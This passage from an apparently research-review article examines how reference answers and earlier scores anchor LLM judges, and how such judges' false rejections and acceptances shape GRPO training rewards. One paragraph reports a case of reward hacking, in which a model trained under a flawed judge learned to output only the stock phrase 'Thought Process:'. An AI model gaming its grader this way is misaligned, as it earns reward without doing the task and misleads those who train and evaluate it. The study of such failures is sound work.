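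The older model had classified the other 219 cases correctly, so the researchers made up a wrong earlier label for each. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these cases correctly without the made-up label. When the label was included, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 17 of those 167 cases (10.18%).

The team tried two remedies: asking the judge to reason step by step and warning it to ignore earlier scores. The table shows how much GPT-4.1's scores on the summary shifted in total and how many correct labels switched to the wrong one.

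| Prompt | Shift in score | Labels switched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.63 | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | −0.46 | 7 of 163 |

Neither remedy reduced the total shift in scores, though that test used only one text. The warning did reduce the number of switched labels, but even with the warning, corrections fell from 29.7% to 22.5% when the prompt contained the older model's wrong label.

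It can be reasonable for a judge to take an earlier score into account, because a genuine score is some evidence of quality, and these judges had no information showing that the scores were random. But a judge that is shown an earlier score cannot provide an independent second opinion.

### Scored examples as calibration

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether a scored example helps a judge. They reasoned that a judge scoring answers one at a time has no fixed point on its scale, and that a scored example could provide one.

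The experiment used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question has one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and succeeded only if the good answer scored higher than the other three. The example in the prompt was an answer to a different question, with the score GPT-5.4 had given it earlier.

| Example in the prompt | Success with one score per answer | Success with the average of eight scores |
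|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, the examples improved success by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The margin of error on the 71.7% baseline is 2.1 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. With eight scores per answer, the gain disappeared. Lail and Markham think the examples reduced noise in the scores, which averaging does better. A one-sentence description of what to look for raised success by 3.0 points with one score per answer, more than any example did.

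This test measures ranking, unlike the mean error on the Durham essays. GPT-5.4 saw the same example with all four answers to a question, so an example that made it uniformly harsher would usually leave the winner unchanged. The result therefore shows that a scored example does little to improve ranking, but examples may still help set the general level of marks, as they did with the essays.

### The answer or the number?

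The experiment on earlier scores included no reference answer, so the effect of those scores must come from the earlier verdict and the wording around it, which the experiment does not fully separate. In the calibration test, the example answered another question, so it could not show the judge what was correct. An example from another category also worked as well as a good answer from the same category. The small gain probably came from showing the judge how the scale works.

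The essay judges saw both answers and marks, but the marks are the more likely cause of the drop in error. The guidance scheme described good content without giving any marks, and it barely changed the committee's error and raised Grok's from 9.6 to 14.5. The team also told the judges to use the examples only to calibrate their marks, so the judges were partly following instructions when they moved towards the human average. The team did not test the example essays without their marks. It also did not test a single sentence saying that most scripts earn between 61 and 71, which might have worked just as well.

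In the Ant Group experiment, the reference answer and its score changed together, and they seem to have had different effects. DeepSeek gave fewer fives when the reference was scored 5, presumably because the candidates looked worse beside an excellent answer. If only the reference's score had influenced it, it should have given more. With low-scoring references, three judges gave scores close to the reference's, even though comparison with a weak answer should have made decent candidates look better. The reference's score is the more likely cause there, although a judge that found a candidate similar to the example would also have reason to give it a similar score.

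To separate the effect of the number from that of the answer, researchers could label the same reference answer 2 in some runs and 4 in others, then label both a poor answer and a good one 3. Any change in scores would come from the number in the first comparison and from the answer in the second. Li and colleagues already have reference answers at all five levels, so the experiment would only require changing the labels.

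## Reference answers in judges that supply training rewards

A wrong mark on an exam or a benchmark distorts a score. When marks are used as rewards to train a model, they also change how it answers in future, so anchoring could teach it to avoid good answers that differ from the reference.

### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer earns a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the model answers the same question several times and each answer competes with the others. A checker, which may be an LLM judge or a program that compares text, gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The training software then calculates an advantage for each answer,

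$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that took the same number of points off every answer would do no harm.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers are correct and use the reference's method, two are correct but use another method, and two are wrong. The judge accepts the first four and rejects the rest. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −1.

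| Answers | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with two false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, reference's route | +0.58 | +1 |
| Two correct, another route | +0.58 | −1 |
| Two wrong | −1.73 | −1 |

The two correct answers reached by another route get the same −1 as the wrong ones. If this happened on many questions, the model would gradually stop using that route.

A wrong reference can do more damage. Suppose the judge rejects all six correct answers and accepts one wrong answer because it has the same error as the reference. The accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. If no answer had matched the reference, all eight would have earned 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Errors that the candidate and the reference share therefore matter especially in training, but most experiments with false references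 barely test them.

### How developers train and test these judges

Developers often train the judge as well, on items that each contain a question, a reference, a candidate answer and a label. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge to recheck maths answers that a text-matching program had rejected. Two larger models labelled the answers by comparing them with the references, and one of them also wrote extra correct answers in unusual forms. The team trained the judge on 159,000 items, half of them with correct answers. A judge trained this way learns to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but little in its training teaches it to question a reference.

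VerifyBench tests how well judges make such comparisons. Yan and colleagues collected questions from 41 sources, leaving out proofs and open-ended questions, and had 22 models answer them. At least two people checked each candidate answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The questions are divided equally by answer type into numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple choice and short text. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 answers, 291 of them correct, on which five strong judges had split three to two.

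The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is a baseline calculated from the mix of correct and wrong answers.

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench, no reference | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | – | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8 | 80.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 62.1 | 51.5 |
| xVerify-0.5B, trained as a judge | 82.5 | – | 78.1 |
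| math-verify, a program | 67.0 | – | 76.0 |

Training helps a lot. With half a billion parameters, xVerify-0.5B does about as well on the main set as Llama-3.3-70B, a general model 140 times its size, and much better on the hard one. (Llama-3.3-70B was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the hard set, which lowers its score there.)

Qwen3-235B does no better on the hard set than a judge that rejects everything. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tend to accept wrong answers, which is why most of the disputed answers are wrong. When the reference is correct and the judge has only a final result to compare, it may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one in difficult cases.

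VerifyBench labels an answer correct if its final result agrees with the reference. The annotators could see the reference, and the judge is prompted to ignore errors in the working. An answer with invalid reasoning but a correct result therefore passes, and an answer that matched a wrong reference presumably would too. VerifyBench measures how well a judge compares results, but it can't show whether a wrong reference would mislead the judge.

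The team also used several of these checkers to train Qwen2.5-3B on maths questions. The model improved clearly when gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B supplied the rewards, but some weaker judges left it worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, place the judge accuracy that separates these outcomes somewhere between 81% and 92%. All the checkers used the same references, so these runs show the harm from poor comparison but not the effect of the reference itself. Better comparison doesn't always help much. Gupta and Joshi report that a version of xVerify was far more accurate than math-verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more.

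### One teacher, three kinds of reference solution

Ordinary GRPO penalises every step of a solution with a wrong answer, although many of the steps may be valid. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 maths solutions and found that 49.9% of the steps in those with wrong answers were correct. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to find the first mistake and applies the main penalty only from there onwards. The judge is a larger model, called the teacher, that first solves the question itself. It then uses its own solution as the reference to find the first wrong sentence in the student model's solution.

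Teachers make mistakes too, so the team tested how much the reference matters. They took 100 student solutions to competition maths problems, half with correct answers, and experts marked the first wrong sentence in the other half. Three teachers then judged the solutions against a reference, which was either the teacher's own solution, a correct one or an incorrect one. The team doesn't name the frontier model.

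| Teacher | Accuracy: own solution | Correct reference | Incorrect reference | Distance from first mistake: own solution | Correct reference | Incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 91% | 60% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 86% | 93% | 51% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Frontier model | 91% | 92% | 81% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The distance is the average number of sentences between the teacher's choice and the experts'. An incorrect reference made all three teachers worse at both tasks. Gemma's 51% is barely better than the 50% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

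Most of the errors seem to be false rejections. With an incorrect reference, Gemma rejected 44 of the 50 correct solutions, Qwen 36 and the frontier model 15, compared with 7 to 9 when the reference was correct. The paper defines its two types of error inconsistently, but reading these errors as false rejections fits what the team observed during training, when teachers rejected some answers that an automatic check had accepted. The teachers accepted only four or five of the wrong solutions, but there is no sign that the students' errors matched those in the references.

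Some of this deference comes from the prompt, which describes the reference as an expert's work and states that a solution with the same final answer is "almost always correct". The prompt also tells the teacher to accept other valid approaches and to give the student the benefit of the doubt. When the teacher was Gemma or Qwen and the reference was wrong, these instructions did little to help correct solutions.

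The teachers' mistakes did less harm than the results with incorrect references would suggest. Qwen solved 65% of the problems. If it judged with 91% accuracy when its solution was right and 60% when its solution was wrong, its overall accuracy would be about 80%, but its actual accuracy was 88%. One likely reason is that the teacher failed mostly on hard problems, where the student had usually failed too, so rejecting the student's answer was correct.

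Teachers sometimes examined the student's reasoning even when they had a correct reference. In one problem, the student had to count the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. It answered 450, which is correct, but only because two errors cancelled out. It counted five possible even first digits instead of four, since 0 can't come first, and four odd ones instead of five. The teacher, Qwen, flagged the faulty reasoning although the final answer matched the reference. Accuracy was measured with an automatic check of final answers only, so some of the rejections counted as false may be justified.

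Cliff filters out bad references by checking the teacher's final answer against the answer key. If the two don't match, the training software falls back on ordinary GRPO for that question. The filter would still let through a solution like the one above, which reaches the right answer by invalid steps. An error in the key could also make it exclude a sound solution or admit a flawed one.

The team then trained two student models with and without the filter. Without it, average accuracy on four maths tests fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points with Qwen and Gemma as teachers, and by 0.3 to 0.8 points with the frontier model. Han and colleagues attribute the larger drops to wrong references. But the version without the filter also stopped checking the students' answers against the key, so the teacher's other misjudgements went uncorrected, and the experiment doesn't show how much each problem contributed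 to the drops.

### A simple model of false rejections

References can cause false rejections in training by being wrong, or by being right but different from the candidate. A rough estimate of the total needs four numbers:

- $e$ is the share of references that are wrong.
- $d$ is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects when the reference is wrong.
- $a$ is the share of correct answers that take another route.
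- $b$ is the share of those that the judge rejects when the reference is right.

If the judge accepts every correct answer that takes the same route as a right reference, the false rejection rate is

$$ed + (1-e)ab.$$

To illustrate, let 5% of references be wrong, let the judge reject 90% of correct answers in those cases, let 20% of correct answers take another route, and let the judge reject 30% of those when the reference is right. The rate is then

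$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.045 + 0.057 = 0.102.$$

These values are invented, although 0.9 is close to Gemma's 44 out of 50. Replacing 0.9 with the frontier model's 15 out of 50 lowers the total to 0.072.

The judge rejects about 10% of correct answers overall, with a rate of 4.5% for those that use the reference's method and 33% for those that use another. Correcting every wrong reference would reduce the overall rate to 6%, but the judge would still reject 30% of correct answers that use a different method. Better references alone would therefore do little to keep a model from losing its other methods.

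The two sources of error also affect training differently. A wrong reference applies to every answer to a question, so the judge may reject the whole group, in which case the model just learns nothing from that question. When the reference is right but the judge accepts only some of the correct answers, GRPO pushes the model away from the route the judge rejects and towards the one it accepts.

### What false rejections do to a trained model

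Xu and colleagues measured how often a program, rather than an LLM judge, rejected correct answers. Of 226,000 answers that a widely used maths checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in wording, formatting or notation. The program falsely rejected about a fifth of the model's answers during training. In the early stages, it marked every answer wrong for half the questions, while LLM labellers did so for only 35%. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if every answer earns 0, so these errors wasted many useful questions.

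Adding TinyV to recheck the rejections raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for a version specialised in maths. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from one test, which an LLM graded because its answers are hard to match. Its scores on the other three tests changed by between −1.2 and +1.0 points. The team had also chosen training questions on which the program was known to wrongly reject answers, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

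Anchoring did not cause these rejections, because a text-matching program has no judgement for the reference to influence. They are still relevant, because a correct answer that gets a reward of 0 affects training the same way whatever the reason.

An LLM judge may accept wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a program and an LLM as checkers of 500 maths answers. The program rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. One of the answers it rejected was 0.028672, which equals the reference answer, 448/15625. The LLM rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

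Gupta and Joshi conclude that false acceptances are the greater danger when a model can learn to cause them. In one case they describe, an LLM judge tended to reward answers that opened with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". Such a judge gives the reference too little weight, which is the opposite of anchoring.

### Training on wrong references

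Gupta and Joshi summarise a direct test of wrong references, in which researchers replaced correct references with a model's own wrong answers. The trained model's average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Random errors in the rewards often do less damage because the model cannot learn a pattern from them. But the model was already inclined to make these errors, so training could reward it for repeating them. Only rechecking the references helped, whereas a method that corrects rewards for a known error rate did not, even when the researchers gave it the true rate.

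After training on these references, the model also had a lower pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The fall suggests that the model lost methods that sometimes worked. But any checker that followed the wrong references, even a simple program, would have this effect, so the experiment shows the harm done by wrong references rather than by anchoring.

Another approach uses the model's most common answer to each question as the reference, much as MT-Bench used GPT-4's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which only 37% of these references were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most of the model's answers were wrong in different ways, so the checker usually rejected them correctly even when the reference was also wrong. This protection weakens as the model's answers become more alike. In another run, the share of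 correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the average reward kept rising.

This kind of training can also narrow the range of problems a model solves, even when its score doesn't fall. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, yet accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

### A proof grader as the source of rewards

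A training judge for proofs has to deal with proofs that take a different route from the reference, as well as with wrong references. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. The model wrote 16 proofs for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B marked each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme written by Gemini 3 Pro. GRPO used these marks as rewards.

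Before training, the team tested whether the judge should also see a reference proof. Three versions of the judge marked proofs of 60 training problems, and the team compared their marks with Gemini 3 Pro's. They compared how far each mark was above or below the average for the same problem, because uniform harshness doesn't affect GRPO. Adding the reference proof increased the average error for all three, from 1.19 to 1.26 points for the version they chose, from 1.17 to 1.19 for one that reasoned for longer, and from 1.16 to 1.24 for a larger model. The team therefore left the reference proof out.

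The differences are small and were measured against another model's marks. Ma and colleagues, who used human marks, also found that adding a solution to a marking scheme usually didn't reduce the error. The reference may still have had an indirect influence, since Qu and colleagues followed Ma and colleagues' method of deriving the scheme from an official solution. They prompted the judge to credit other valid methods, but also to deduct marks automatically for omitting a step in the scheme, which could penalise those methods.

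The model had first learned to imitate proofs by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then raised its score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. On questions with a final answer, its score rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs. An experienced human marker read a sample of them and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit its grader.

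The marker noticed a strong preference for long calculations in geometry. The team suspects that current reinforcement learning methods favour this style over structural insight. A marking scheme based on a calculation-heavy solution could have the same effect, but the team did not test different schemes or train a model with the reference proof in the judge's prompt.

Xie and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single solution. They had GPT-5 solve each problem several times and derived the grading criteria from both the correct and the flawed attempts, with bonus points for valuable extras such as another solution path. Average accuracy on six maths tests was 2.8 to 3.6 percentage points higher than with an earlier method that also used grading criteria. But they also assigned the grading points to individual steps and did not compare their criteria with criteria from a single reference,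 so the gain may not come from including alternative solution paths at all.

None of these studies isolates anchoring as the cause of a trained model's behaviour. Verma and colleagues, who studied reference sequences of tool calls, state that they did not test training. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same judge. The judge's reference solutions would be correct for both copies, but would take one route for the first copy and a different route for the second. If each copy came to favour the route in its own reference solutions, the references would be the cause.

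### Open-ended questions

References can also help with questions that have no single correct answer. Gupta and Joshi report that a model scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after training with grading criteria that drew on reference answers, and 32.0 with criteria written without them. A judge can use criteria to check what an answer should contain without seeing the reference's wording, although the criteria may still leave out good points that aren't in the reference.

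Some methods use no judge and instead reward the model for giving the reference answer a high probability. This comes close to directly rewarding resemblance to the reference, and Gupta and Joshi report that it under-rewards correct paraphrases.
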